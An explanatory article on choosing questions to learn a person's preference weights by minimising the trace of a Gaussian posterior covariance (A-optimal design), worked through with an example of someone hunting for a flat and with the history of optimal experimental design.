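# Choosing questions to learn a person's preferences: minimising the trace of the posterior covariance

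## What does it mean to learn preferences by asking questions?

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person wants by asking them. It is needed by a service that recommends news articles, a consultant who helps a city choose among transport plans, and a robot that should drive the way its passenger likes. People tire of questions quickly, so the asker gets only a few, and much of the research is about how to choose them. In the Bayesian approach, the asker (the agent, from here on) holds a probability distribution over the person's preferences and revises it after every answer. It can then choose each question based on how much uncertainty the answer should remove. One way to measure that uncertainty is to add up the variances of the person's unknown preference weights. Statisticians call a set of questions A-optimal if it minimises this sum.

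The mathematics comes from the statistics of experiments. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace it to the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century, when Ronald Fisher and his collaborators studied how to design experiments to make tests as sensitive as possible. Abraham Wald formally defined the efficiency of a design in 1943, Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its expected gain in information in 1956, and Jack Kiefer named the competing criteria in his work of 1958. Market researchers face a similar problem when they ask shoppers to choose among products to learn how much each attribute matters, and Stanford University lists marketing, psychology and discrete choice theory among the foundations of its course on learning from human preferences. In decision support, the unknown is the set of weights that a decision-maker puts on several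 criteria. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) starts from a prior over those weights and updates it after each reply. Roboticists took up the problem because reward functions, the formulas that define a robot's objective, are hard to write by hand. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studies how to learn them from people instead. The most recent application is to language models, where Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each user by a vector of weights on a set of learned reward functions and estimate the weights from as few as ten answers.

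### A flat-hunter with two wishes

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and cares about light and quiet. The vector x lists a flat's features, measured in steps above or below an ordinary flat, so x = (1, −1) describes a flat one step brighter and one step noisier than usual. Her preference vector θ lists what a step of each feature is worth to her, in tens of euros of monthly rent. The utility of a flat is the weighted sum θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. If θ were (5, 3), she would pay €20 a month more for the bright, noisy flat than for an ordinary one, and €80 more for a flat one step better on both counts. The agent knows x for every flat on the market but does not know θ. It may ask her T questions, where T is called the horizon.

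A weighted sum is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be anything that one can compute about an option. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses the same utility x·θ for the users of a recommender, and mentions richer models that are linear in their parameters but not in an item's attributes. For instance, light multiplied by quiet could be a third feature. Stanford University's lecture slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* score a robot's path by unknown weights on known features. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) have a language model name ten features of news articles, while Shenfeld and colleagues train a neural network to find features in the choices of many earlier users. A missing feature is harder to fix. If the flat-hunter also wants a lift but lifts aren't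 among the features, no question about light and quiet will reveal that.

In the model, θ also stays the same from the first question to the last. Stanford University's *Action*, a textbook chapter, warns that real tastes drift, which matters a lot for a video service that follows its users for years but little for a ten-minute interview. The chapter also distinguishes reducing uncertainty about preferences from acting well while the uncertainty lasts. An agent that asks all T questions before picking a flat has the first aim while it is asking.

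### Beliefs before the first question

The agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. After each answer, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question. Here the prior is Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. Its mean vector m, which is the agent's best guess, and its covariance matrix Σ determine it completely. For the flat-hunter, let m = (4, 4), or €40 a month for a step of either kind, and let Σ be the following matrix.

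| | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Light** | 3 | 2 |
| **Quiet** | 2 | 3 |

The diagonal entries are variances. A variance of 3 means a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a true value of €25 or €55 for a step of light would not be unusual. The off-diagonal 2 is the covariance between the two weights. It is positive, which means that people who would pay a lot for light tend to pay a lot for quiet too, perhaps because they have more to spend.

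On a graph with the weight on light along the horizontal axis and the weight on quiet along the vertical axis, every possible person is a point, and the prior is a cloud of points around (4, 4). Because the weights rise and fall together, the cloud is an ellipse stretched along the upward diagonal. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (5, 5), so the upward diagonal is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the downward diagonal is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the ellipse, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. So the agent is quite unsure how much the woman would pay for comfort overall, and fairly sure how she would trade light against quiet. The axis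 with the largest eigenvalue is called the principal direction.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, here 3 + 3 = 6. It also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, 5 + 1, and rotating the axes of the graph doesn't change it. The trace of Σ is the total variance remaining in the agent's beliefs about θ.

A belief about the two weights implies a belief about the utility of every flat in the city. The utility of a flat with features x has mean m·x and variance xᵀΣx, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The variance is 10 for a flat one step better on both features, but only 2 for the bright, noisy flat. *The Knowledge Gradient Policy Using A Sparse Additive Belief Model* (Li, Liu and Powell, 2015) describes this as an advantage of linear models, since a belief about a few coefficients can replace separate beliefs about thousands or even millions of alternatives.

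The numbers in a prior are often rough. Handa and colleagues ask their language model to rank ten features by importance, then centre every weight on zero and reduce the spread in equal steps down the ranking. They draw the weights independently, so none are correlated at the start. A Gaussian also allows negative weights, which suits a person who likes street noise. It is a poor fit for some other problems. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* restricts its weights to values between 0 and 1 that sum to one, which no Gaussian satisfies exactly.

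### What one answer does

A question asks about one combination of features, the query direction u, and the answer is

y = u·θ + ε,

where ε is a Gaussian error with mean zero and variance σ², the answer noise. The errors of different answers are independent. Let σ² = 1 for the flat-hunter, so that her answers typically miss her true valuation by about €10. With u = (1, 0) the question is how much more rent she would pay for a flat that is one step brighter and otherwise ordinary. With u = (0.71, −0.71) it concerns somewhat more light at the price of somewhat more noise.

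Before she replies, the agent can forecast the reply. The forecast has mean u·m and variance σ² + uᵀΣu, the noise plus the agent's own uncertainty in the direction of the question. The covariance between her weights and her reply is the vector Σu. Weights and reply together follow one joint Gaussian distribution, and the standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian on another gives the new mean and covariance:

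m′ = m + Σu (y − u·m) / (σ² + uᵀΣu)

Σ′ = Σ − Σu uᵀΣ / (σ² + uᵀΣu)

Duran-Martin (2025) derives the update this way in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*. The term y − u·m is the surprise, the gap between her reply and the forecast. The vector Σu / (σ² + uᵀΣu) is the gain, which sets how far each weight moves per unit of surprise and is smaller when her answers are noisier. In the second equation, the variance of the beliefs along any direction v falls by (vᵀΣu)² / (σ² + uᵀΣu), so it falls in every direction whose value is correlated with the reply and never rises.

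Suppose the agent asks about light alone, with u = (1, 0). Then Σu = (3, 2), the forecast has variance 3 + 1 = 4, and the gain is (0.75, 0.5). She answers €60 where the agent expected €40, so the surprise is 2 and the mean moves from (4, 4) to (5.5, 5). The estimate for quiet rises by €10, even though the question was only about light, because the two have a covariance of 2 in the prior. The new matrix Σ′ has rows (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and the trace drops from 6 to 2.75. On the graph, the ellipse has shrunk and rotated so that its long axis points mostly along quiet.

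*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) gives the formula for a single feature with unit noise: a variance P becomes P / (1 + Pu²). With P = 3 and u = 1, the new variance is 0.75, the figure for light above. With u = 10, it is about 0.01. By this formula, asking about a flat ten steps brighter reduces the variance more than any sensible question, because the quantity being asked about grows tenfold while the noise stays at €10. Nobody could answer that precisely, so the model limits u, usually to a length of at most one.

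Huan and colleagues write the covariance update in terms of the precision, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. For one question, the update is Σ′⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + uuᵀ/σ². Each question adds its own term, so the order of the questions doesn't affect the final covariance. If the agent asks about light and quiet, in either order, it ends with a covariance matrix with rows (0.67, 0.17) and (0.17, 0.67) and a trace of 1.33. Because the prior supplies a full-rank matrix Σ⁻¹ to start from, one answer is enough for a proper posterior over two weights or ten, whereas ordinary least squares would need at least as many answers as weights.

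The reply y appears in the equation for the mean but not in the one for the covariance, as Huan and colleagues point out for linear-Gaussian models in general. If the flat-hunter had said €200, the best guess would have jumped to (16, 12), but Σ′ would have been the same. The agent can therefore work out before it asks a question how uncertain it will be afterwards. In a real interview, though, an answer five times the expected one ought to raise doubts about the noise level or the prior. An agent can treat σ² as unknown and learn it too, and then the answers do affect the covariance. Huan and colleagues note that treating σ² as unknown generally changes the design criteria, though Bayesian A-optimality still applies under one common prior for σ² (the inverse gamma).

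The model also assumes that a person can put a price on a step of daylight, which few people can do in practice. Handa et al. and Shenfeld et al. instead use comparison questions, where the person says only which of two options they prefer. After such an answer, the posterior is no longer Gaussian.

### Lists, greedy policies and plans

An agent that will ask several questions needs a rule for choosing them throughout the interview. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) calls such a rule a policy and defines it as a set of functions, one for each experiment, mapping the current state to the next experiment. In the flat-hunter's case, the state is the pair (m, Σ), and each function maps that pair to a query direction.

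An agent with a fixed list of questions doesn't use the state. It chooses all T directions beforehand and asks them regardless of her replies, as in a printed questionnaire. Huan and Marzouk call this batch or open-loop design. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024), which covers collecting human judgements to train preference models, uses the word "policy" differently, for a probability distribution over possible questions. This is closer to a questionnaire than to a rule for reacting to answers.

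A greedy policy picks the question with the best immediate effect given the current state, as if the interview ended after that question. Handa and colleagues and *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) both choose questions this way, but they measure the effect by entropy instead of the trace.

A planned policy chooses the present question for what the whole remaining interview can achieve. Dynamic programming finds it by working backwards from the last question. Let J(t, m, Σ) be the smallest expected final trace that the agent can still reach when it has asked t questions and holds the beliefs (m, Σ). After the last question there is nothing left to choose, so J(T, m, Σ) is simply the trace of Σ. At every earlier point

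J(t, m, Σ) = the minimum over u of E[ J(t + 1, m′, Σ′) ],

where the expectation E averages over the replies she might give. Huan and Marzouk point out that the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows exponentially with the number of stages, so planners usually have to approximate. *Preference Construction* (2025), a work on decision support, treats the interview as a Markov decision problem and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the more promising branches of the tree of questions and answers instead of visiting them all.

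For the flat-hunter, averaging over replies has no effect, because Σ′ is the same for every reply. If only the final trace matters, the best plan is a fixed list of questions, which the agent can compute before it meets her. The greedy policy also produces a list that can be computed in advance, though it may be a worse one.

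## Why measure what is still unknown by the trace?

After its last question, the agent must choose a vector a as its estimate of θ. Suppose the loss is the squared distance ‖a − θ‖², the sum of the squared errors in the individual weights. If a woman's true weights are (5, 3) and the agent estimates (5, 4), the loss is 1. Under this loss, the trace of the posterior covariance is the expected loss of the agent's best estimate.

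### From squared error to the trace

Let the beliefs after the interview have mean m′ and covariance Σ′. Write the error as a − θ = (a − m′) + (m′ − θ) and take its squared length. The cross term 2(a − m′)·(m′ − θ) averages to zero, because θ equals m′ on average under the agent's beliefs. The average of ‖m′ − θ‖² is the sum of the variances of the weights, which is the trace. Hence

E‖a − θ‖² = ‖a − m′‖² + tr Σ′.

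The agent controls only the first term, which is zero when a = m′. So the posterior mean is the best estimate, and its expected loss is tr Σ′. This holds for any posterior distribution with finite variances.

Before the interview, the agent must also average over the replies it might get. The resulting expected loss is called the Bayes risk. In the linear-Gaussian model, Σ′ doesn't depend on the reply, so the Bayes risk is tr Σ′. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) proves this result in a similar way. For the flat-hunter, the question about light lowers the expected squared error from 6 to 2.75. The root-mean-square distance between estimate and truth falls from about €24 to about €17.

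A second proof holds the person fixed and lets the replies vary. Alexanderian (2023), in *On Bayes risk of the posterior mean in linear inverse problems*, splits the expected squared error for a given θ into a squared bias and a variance that comes from the noise. After the question about light, the variance is 0.81 for every woman, but the bias depends on her tastes. If her true weights are (4, 4), as the agent guessed, the bias is zero. If they are (5, 3), her high value for light raises the average estimate of what she would pay for quiet to €45, when the true figure is €30, and the expected squared error is 3.1. For (6, 2) it is 10.1. The agent can't compute the bias in a real interview, because it depends on the unknown θ, but it can average the expected squared error over the prior, which again gives 2.75. The trace therefore measures the agent's average error across the people its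 prior describes, and the error can be much larger for a woman with unusual tastes.

An agent that minimises the trace also chooses the question whose answer is expected to move its best guess the most, because the drop in the trace equals the expected squared distance that the posterior mean moves. In the example, the surprise has variance 4 and the gain is (0.75, 0.5), so the expected squared distance is 4 × (0.75² + 0.5²) = 3.25, which equals the drop in the trace from 6 to 2.75.

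Squared distance counts equal errors in any two weights equally, so the trace depends on the units of the features. If the agent measured light in half steps, the weight on light would halve, its variance would fall to a quarter, and questions about light would look less useful. *Bayesian Experimental Design*, a 1995 review by Chaloner and Verdinelli, allows for this with a more general quadratic loss, (a − θ)ᵀA(a − θ), whose expected value is tr(AΣ′). The matrix A sets how much each error counts. One natural choice for A is the average of xxᵀ over the flats on the market, because tr(AΣ′) is then the average squared error in the predicted utility of a flat. If the features are uncorrelated across the market, with mean zero and variance one, this A is the identity matrix and tr(AΣ′) is the plain trace. So an agent that uses the plain trace should probably standardise its features first.

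### The same criterion without a prior

The classical version of A-optimality has no prior, and estimates θ by ordinary least squares. Let S = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_T u_Tᵀ collect the questions. The information matrix is S/σ², and its inverse is the covariance of the least-squares estimate. The two versions of the criterion are

classical: minimise tr (S/σ²)⁻¹

Bayesian: minimise tr (Σ⁻¹ + S/σ²)⁻¹

where Σ is the prior covariance. They differ only by the prior precision Σ⁻¹.

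The term Σ⁻¹ matters most at the start of an interview. Until there are as many questions as weights, S has no inverse and the classical criterion is infinite for every possible list, so it can't be used to compare first questions. The Bayesian criterion stays finite because the sum with Σ⁻¹ always has an inverse.

The prior precision can be read as a set of questions already answered. *Computing optimal experimental designs with respect to a compound Bayes risk criterion* (2017) points out that if the added matrix is the information from some initial trials, the Bayesian problem is the same as choosing the best classical supplement to those trials. The flat-hunter's prior, with its variances of 1 and 5 along the two diagonals, carries as much information as one answered question about trading light against quiet plus a fifth of a question about comfort overall.

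Making the prior flatter shows how the two versions are related. The table gives the trace at three points in the interview, with the flat-hunter's prior covariance multiplied by 10 and by 100.

| Prior covariance | Before any question | After light | After light and quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ | 6 | 2.75 | 1.33 |
| 10Σ | 60 | 18.1 | 1.89 |
| 100Σ | 600 | 168 | 1.99 |
| Flat limit | infinite | infinite | 2 |

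As the prior becomes vaguer, the trace after two questions approaches the classical value of 2, while the trace after one question grows without bound. Chaloner and Verdinelli conclude that Bayesian designs approach the classical ones when the prior is vague or the number of observations is large. But a preference interview often has few questions and a prior that matters.

An informative prior can change a design drastically. Chaloner and Verdinelli consider an experiment that compares several new treatments with a control, and minimise the total variance of the differences. With four new treatments, 60 subjects and no prior, the best design gives the control to 20 subjects and each new treatment to 10. If the experimenter already knows the control's effect precisely, the best design may give the control to nobody. They concede that some experimenters would find this unappealing, or deny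 that it was an experiment. Similarly, an agent interviewing a person may be so confident about one weight that it asks only about the others, and if that confidence was misplaced, the answers may never reveal the mistake.

### Whole questions and fractions of questions

An agent can ask a question once, twice or not at all. Statisticians call a design with whole-number counts exact. An approximate design gives each question a weight instead, with weights w₁, w₂, … that are non-negative and sum to one, and its matrix is the weighted average

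M = w₁u₁u₁ᵀ + w₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

For T questions, S is then T times M. In the classical criterion, T only rescales the result, so the best proportions are the same for ten questions as for a thousand. In the Bayesian criterion, T stays inside the inverse, as (Σ⁻¹ + TM/σ²)⁻¹, and the best proportions change with the number of questions. *Batch-based Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) therefore has the weights add up to a fixed number of observations.

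Approximate designs are popular because they are much easier to compute. The trace of M⁻¹ is a convex function of the weights, so a search that can no longer improve has found the best design. Finding an exact design is a hard integer problem in general. One can round an approximate design to whole numbers, which does little harm when there are many questions but can do more when there are few. Suppose the flat-hunter will answer only questions about light alone or quiet alone, and the agent has no prior. The ideal weights are one half each. With three questions, the agent must ask about one feature twice and the other once, for a trace of 1.5 against an ideal of 1.33. With 21 questions, a split of 11 and 10 is only 0.2% worse than the ideal.

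### How to check that a design is optimal

There is a test that certifies an approximate design without comparing it to any other. Start from a design with matrix M and move a small fraction α of its weight onto one question u, so that the matrix becomes (1 − α)M + αuuᵀ. Differentiating the trace of the inverse at α = 0 gives

tr M⁻¹ − uᵀM⁻²u.

If this is negative for some allowed u, moving weight to that question lowers the trace, and the design was not optimal. An optimal design must therefore satisfy

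uᵀM⁻²u ≤ tr M⁻¹ for every allowed u.

The condition is also sufficient. The derivative towards any mixture of questions is the weighted average of the derivatives towards each of them, so if no single question helps, no mixture does. On a convex function, a point with no downhill direction is the minimum. The questions that the design uses satisfy the condition with equality, because the average of uᵀM⁻²u under the design's weights is tr(M⁻²M) = tr M⁻¹, and under the condition no term exceeds that average.

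If a design for two features puts two thirds of the weight on light and one third on quiet, then tr M⁻¹ = 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. The question about quiet scores 9, which is above 4.5, so the design is not optimal and quiet needs more weight.

Now suppose the agent can ask about any direction of length at most one in d dimensions, and try M = I/d, where I is the identity matrix. Then M⁻¹ = dI and tr M⁻¹ = d². Every u of length one gives uᵀM⁻²u = d², and shorter ones give less, so the design passes the test. Without a prior, the best approximate design therefore learns equally about all directions, for instance by putting weight 1/d on each of d perpendicular questions. Other designs give the same matrix. In the plane, three equally weighted questions spaced 60 degrees apart also give I/2, so three whole questions can reach the ideal trace of 1.33 if the agent can choose their directions.

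With a prior, the same differentiation gives the condition uᵀΣ′²u ≤ tr(Σ′²M), where Σ′ is the posterior covariance the design would produce. For the flat-hunter and two questions, an even design with M = I/2 makes the right side 0.47, but the left side is 0.69 for a question along the upward diagonal. The even design is no longer optimal because the prior variance is already smaller along the downward diagonal.

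Kiefer (1974), in *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)*, put tests of this kind into one theory that covers A-optimality and other criteria. The trace is linear in the covariance matrix, and Kiefer credits the earlier theory of linear criteria to Samuel Karlin, William Studden and Valerii Fedorov.

### Where the criterion came from

Optimal design is older than the trace criterion. Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, asked where an experimenter should place a limited number of observations to learn the most about a polynomial curve. She minimised the largest standard deviation of the fitted curve within the observed range. For the flat-hunter, this would mean reducing the agent's uncertainty about whichever flat on the market it can predict least well. For a straight line with constant noise, the best design is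 two equal groups of observations as far apart as possible. For a curve of degree n, up to the sixth, she found that it is n + 1 equal groups at particular points. Observations at so few points can't reveal that the curve has a different form, so she also worked out compromises that spread some of them evenly over the range. The same worry applies to any agent that trusts its list of features.

The trace appears in *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory* (Elfving, 1952). Gustav Elfving, a Finnish mathematician, came to the problem through a seminar talk at Cornell University's School of Agriculture (Draper, Mäkeläinen and colleagues, *Gustav Elfving*). He considered two unknown coefficients and a list of observations that the experimenter can repeat at will, and asked which to use and in what proportions. To estimate both coefficients, he minimised the trace of the covariance of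 the least-squares estimate, and found that two or three different observations are enough. He used proportions instead of whole counts, arguing that proportions can vary almost continuously in large samples.

Elfving's solution was geometric. In an optimal design, the vectors of all the observations used lie on an ellipse around the origin, and no available observation lies outside it. The modern test has the same geometry, since the points with uᵀM⁻²u = tr M⁻¹ form an ellipse. Draper and colleagues note that Elfving showed only that the condition is necessary.

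A year later, *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters* (Chernoff, 1953) extended the result to models in which the information from an experiment depends on the unknown parameters. Its designs are "locally" optimal, meaning best near an assumed value of those parameters. When all k parameters are to be estimated, k(k + 1)/2 distinct experiments are enough to get close to the optimal design in large samples. Two parameters therefore need at most three distinct experiments, which agrees with Elfving, and ten parameters need at most 55.

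Some of Elfving's later work comes close to preference elicitation. In 1955 he joined a group at Columbia University that studied how to pick items for psychological tests. The observations could not be repeated, unlike measurements in a field trial. He showed that the best solution for estimating a single combination of k unknowns uses some items fully and at most k fractionally. He had less success with many unknowns at once, because his geometric method worked for only two or three. In *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems*, Kiefer and Wolfowitz set out to develop computational procedures instead.

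The Bayesian argument came from Lindley. Chaloner and Verdinelli report that in 1972 he described design as a decision in two stages. The experimenter first chooses the design, then sees the data and makes a final decision. The best design is the one that gives the final decision the highest expected utility. If that decision is an estimate and the loss is quadratic, this leads to minimising the trace of the posterior covariance.

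Chaloner and Verdinelli also asked whether the other common criteria follow from a utility function. D-optimality minimises the determinant of Σ′, and so the volume of the uncertainty ellipsoid. It follows from valuing an experiment by its information gain. E-optimality minimises the largest eigenvalue of Σ′, which is the variance in the direction where the agent knows least. They could find no utility function that leads to it. Lecture notes from ZIB, a mathematics institute in Berlin, describe A-optimality, the trace criterion, as minimising the diagonal of the smallest upright box around the ellipsoid. The criteria often favour different questions, and the trace has the clearest justification when the agent's task is to estimate the weights themselves. As late as 1995, Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of almost no scientific experiment that anyone had formally designed by Bayesian methods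 before running it.

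## Which direction should the agent ask about next?

After one numerical answer, the posterior covariance is Σ minus the matrix Σu uᵀΣ / (σ² + uᵀΣu). The trace of Σu uᵀΣ is the squared length of the vector Σu, or uᵀΣ²u. So a question lowers the trace by

uᵀΣ²u / (σ² + uᵀΣu).

The numerator adds up the squared covariances between the reply and each weight, and the denominator is the reply's variance. A question therefore scores well if its answer is correlated with many weights the agent doesn't know, and badly if the answer is mostly noise. For a question about light alone, the formula gives 13/4 = 3.25, which is the drop in the trace from 6 to 2.75. *Linearly Reconfigurable Kalman Filtering for a Vector Process* (2012) has the same expression for a filter that tracks a changing state and can choose what to measure.

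### The longest axis of the ellipse

Suppose the agent may ask about any direction of length one. Then u·u = 1, so σ² equals uᵀ(σ²I)u, and the fall in the trace becomes

uᵀΣ²u / uᵀ(σ²I + Σ)u.

The matrices above and below the line have the same eigenvectors as Σ. Call them v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and write u = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where the squares of the coefficients sum to one. The fall is then

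(c₁²λ₁² + c₂²λ₂² + …) / (c₁²(σ² + λ₁) + c₂²(σ² + λ₂) + …).

This reduction in the trace is a weighted average of the numbers λᵢ²/(σ² + λᵢ), with weights proportional to cᵢ²(σ² + λᵢ). A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged, which is λ₁²/(σ² + λ₁) because λ²/(σ² + λ) grows with λ and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The agent achieves this maximum reduction by asking along the principal direction, v₁, so that is the best next question.

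For the flat-hunter, that direction is u = (0.71, 0.71), so the agent asks how much more rent she would pay for a flat that is 0.71 steps brighter and 0.71 steps quieter. The variance along the upward diagonal falls from 5 to 5/6, the variance along the downward diagonal stays at 1, and the trace drops by 4.17, from 6 to 1.83. A question about the trade-off between light and quiet, u = (0.71, −0.71), would have lowered the trace by only 0.5. A question about light alone points halfway between the two diagonals and would have lowered it by 3.25, which is three quarters of 4.17 plus one quarter of 0.5.

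Asking about v₁ is optimal for a greedy agent under both D-optimality and E-optimality. D-optimality maximises the information gain, ½ log(1 + uᵀΣu/σ²), and Liu, Chong and Scharf (2012) point out in *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* that uᵀΣu is largest along v₁. For E-optimality, there are two limits on how far any question of length one can reduce the largest eigenvalue. Some direction in the plane of v₁ and v₂ is uncorrelated with the reply, so a variance of at least λ₂ remains. The variance along v₁ also can't fall below λ₁σ²/(λ₁ + σ²), its value after a question about v₁ itself. Asking about v₁ brings the largest eigenvalue down to the higher of these two limits, so no other question does better. This assumes that the agent can ask about any direction of length one and that all the replies are equally noisy.

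### The algorithm and its computing cost

The rule gives a short algorithm.

1. Start with the prior mean m and covariance Σ.
2. Find the eigenvector u of Σ with the largest eigenvalue λ, and scale it to length one.
3. Ask about u and record the reply y.
4. Add λu(y − u·m)/(σ² + λ) to m, and subtract λ²uuᵀ/(σ² + λ) from Σ.
5. Stop if T questions have gone by or if the largest eigenvalue is small enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

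*Info-Greedy Sequential Adaptive Compressed Sensing* (Braun, Pokutta and Xie, 2014) calls this Info-Greedy Sensing. The paper uses it for compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has components. It chooses measurements by information gain, but for Gaussian beliefs and evenly distributed noise the steps are the same as those above.

Step 2 takes the most computation. The power method finds the principal direction by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by Σ, because each multiplication stretches the component along v₁ the most. For the flat-hunter, (1, 0) becomes (3, 2), then (13, 12), then (63, 62), which is close to the diagonal. One multiplication takes about d² operations for d features, so an interview of T questions with t multiplications each takes on the order of tTd² operations. A full eigendecomposition takes on the order of d³.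 With ten features, the difference is negligible. Braun and colleagues worked with signals of up to 5,000 components. One of their signals had a covariance matrix with only three non-zero eigenvalues, and three measurements were enough to recover it precisely.

They also tried the method on the electricity consumption of 58 Californian counties. They fitted a Gaussian to data from 2006 to 2011, then measured weighted totals across counties for 2012. The greedy measurements gave smaller errors than random ones, although so few years allow only a coarse estimate of the covariance. An agent whose prior comes from a handful of earlier interviews would have a similarly coarse estimate.

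### Why the same questions come round again

A question along an eigenvector changes the eigenvalue of that eigenvector and nothing else. As Liu and colleagues show, the eigenvectors of the prior remain the eigenvectors of every later posterior, and the greedy policy just re-sorts them after each answer and takes the one now on top. After k questions along the same eigenvector, its variance is

1 / (1/λ + k/σ²).

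The flat-hunter's interview alternates between the two diagonals.

| Questions asked | Latest question | Variance along upward diagonal | Variance along downward diagonal | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | comfort overall | 0.83 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 2 | light against quiet | 0.83 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 3 | comfort overall | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | light against quiet | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

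After two questions the trace is 1.33, no better than after separate questions about light and quiet. According to *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025), the best complete plan makes the largest variances exactly equal and leaves the rest at their prior values, and the greedy policy only approximates this.

If the prior is equally uncertain in all directions, the agent can start with any question. It can then ask about the features one by one and start again from the first, a pattern that Liu and colleagues call round-robin.

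Because the pattern is regular, the agent can calculate in advance how many questions it needs. To bring every variance down to a target v, it needs (1/v − 1/λ)σ² questions along each eigenvector, rounded up, and none where λ is already below v. For the flat-hunter, a target of 0.25, or a standard deviation of €5, takes four questions about comfort overall and three about light against quiet. Braun and colleagues turn such a count into a guarantee on the length of the error vector. After these seven answers, the estimate lies within about €12 of the truth with 95% probability, if the prior and the noise level are right.

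Braun and colleagues report that the step-by-step method, when given a distorted prior covariance matrix, beat a batch method that measured along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the same matrix. They credit adaptivity, which corrects the covariance as new information comes in. But the replies probably contributed little to the advantage, because they don't affect Σ′ in this model. More likely, the two methods performed differently because they divided their effort differently among the directions.

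If the downward diagonal had a prior variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the agent's first ten questions would all be about comfort overall. A person who hears the same question ten times will probably repeat her first answer, in which case the errors are no longer independent and the later answers add almost nothing. The agent can make this less likely by asking about the same direction with a different pair of flats each time, because only the differences between two flats matter when utility is a weighted sum.

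### How long a question may be

A question of length r in the principal direction reduces the trace by r²λ²/(σ² + r²λ). As r grows, this reduction approaches λ, the whole variance in that direction, so the model limits the length of u. Braun and colleagues also consider a budget for the sum of the squared lengths instead of a limit on each question. One question of length two then uses as much of the budget as four questions of length one, and has the same effect on the covariance as four in the same direction.

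All this assumes that the noise stays the same however large the difference is. If the standard deviation of her error grows in proportion to the length of the question, r cancels out of the formula and a long question is no better than a short one. Liu and colleagues allow for both noise that grows with the question's length and noise that doesn't. Longer questions still help in that case, but the fall in the trace can't exceed λ²/(s² + λ), where s² is the variance of the growing noise at length one.

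Noise can also depend on the direction. Suppose the variance of the flat-hunter's error is u₁² + 4u₂², because she finds quiet harder to price than light. The principal direction is then no longer the best choice, and the criteria favour different questions. To minimise the trace, the agent should ask about (0.94, 0.34), which lowers the trace by 3.68, whereas the principal direction lowers it by 3.33. The greatest information gain comes from (0.98, 0.19), which is closer to asking about light alone. In general, if the noise variance is uᵀNu, the best question for the trace solves Σ²u = μ(N + Σ)u with the largest possible μ. The best question for information gain is the top eigenvector of N⁻¹Σ, as Braun and colleagues derive.

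Comparison questions may even have an ideal distance between the two items. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people struggle to choose between two items that are nearly identical or have too little in common. In their model, a person prefers items close to an ideal point, and the noise grows with the squared distance from that point to each item. The best pair still differs along the principal direction, but a one-dimensional search finds the best distance between the items, which is finite. In simulations with little noise, their method did about as well as an earlier one that doesn't model the noise this way. When the noise parameter was a hundred times larger, it did clearly better.

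### Boxes and catalogues

A limit on the length of u makes proofs easier, but real limits usually apply to each feature separately. For example, if a flat can be at most one step brighter and one step quieter, u lies in a square instead of a circle. The flat-hunter's best question is then the corner (1, 1), and the trace falls to 1.45.

The corner isn't always best. Suppose the two weights were uncorrelated, with variance 5 for light and 1 for quiet. A corner would still give the most information gain, because uᵀΣu is largest there. But asking about light alone would leave the smallest trace, 1.83, compared with 2.29 for a corner. Including quiet in the question adds a little knowledge about quiet but makes the answer a poorer guide to light, where most of the uncertainty is.

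When the options come from a catalogue, the agent can compute the score of every candidate. Here are four pairs of flats, described by how the first differs from the second.

| Brighter by | Quieter by | Length | Fall in trace | Trace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 4.19 | 1.81 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 5.33 |

The second pair lies exactly along the principal direction, but the third is longer and scores best. The longest pair is the worst, because the agent already knows the trade-off it involves fairly well. A market with 1,000 flats has 499,500 pairs, and a computer can score them all in about a second if each flat has ten features.

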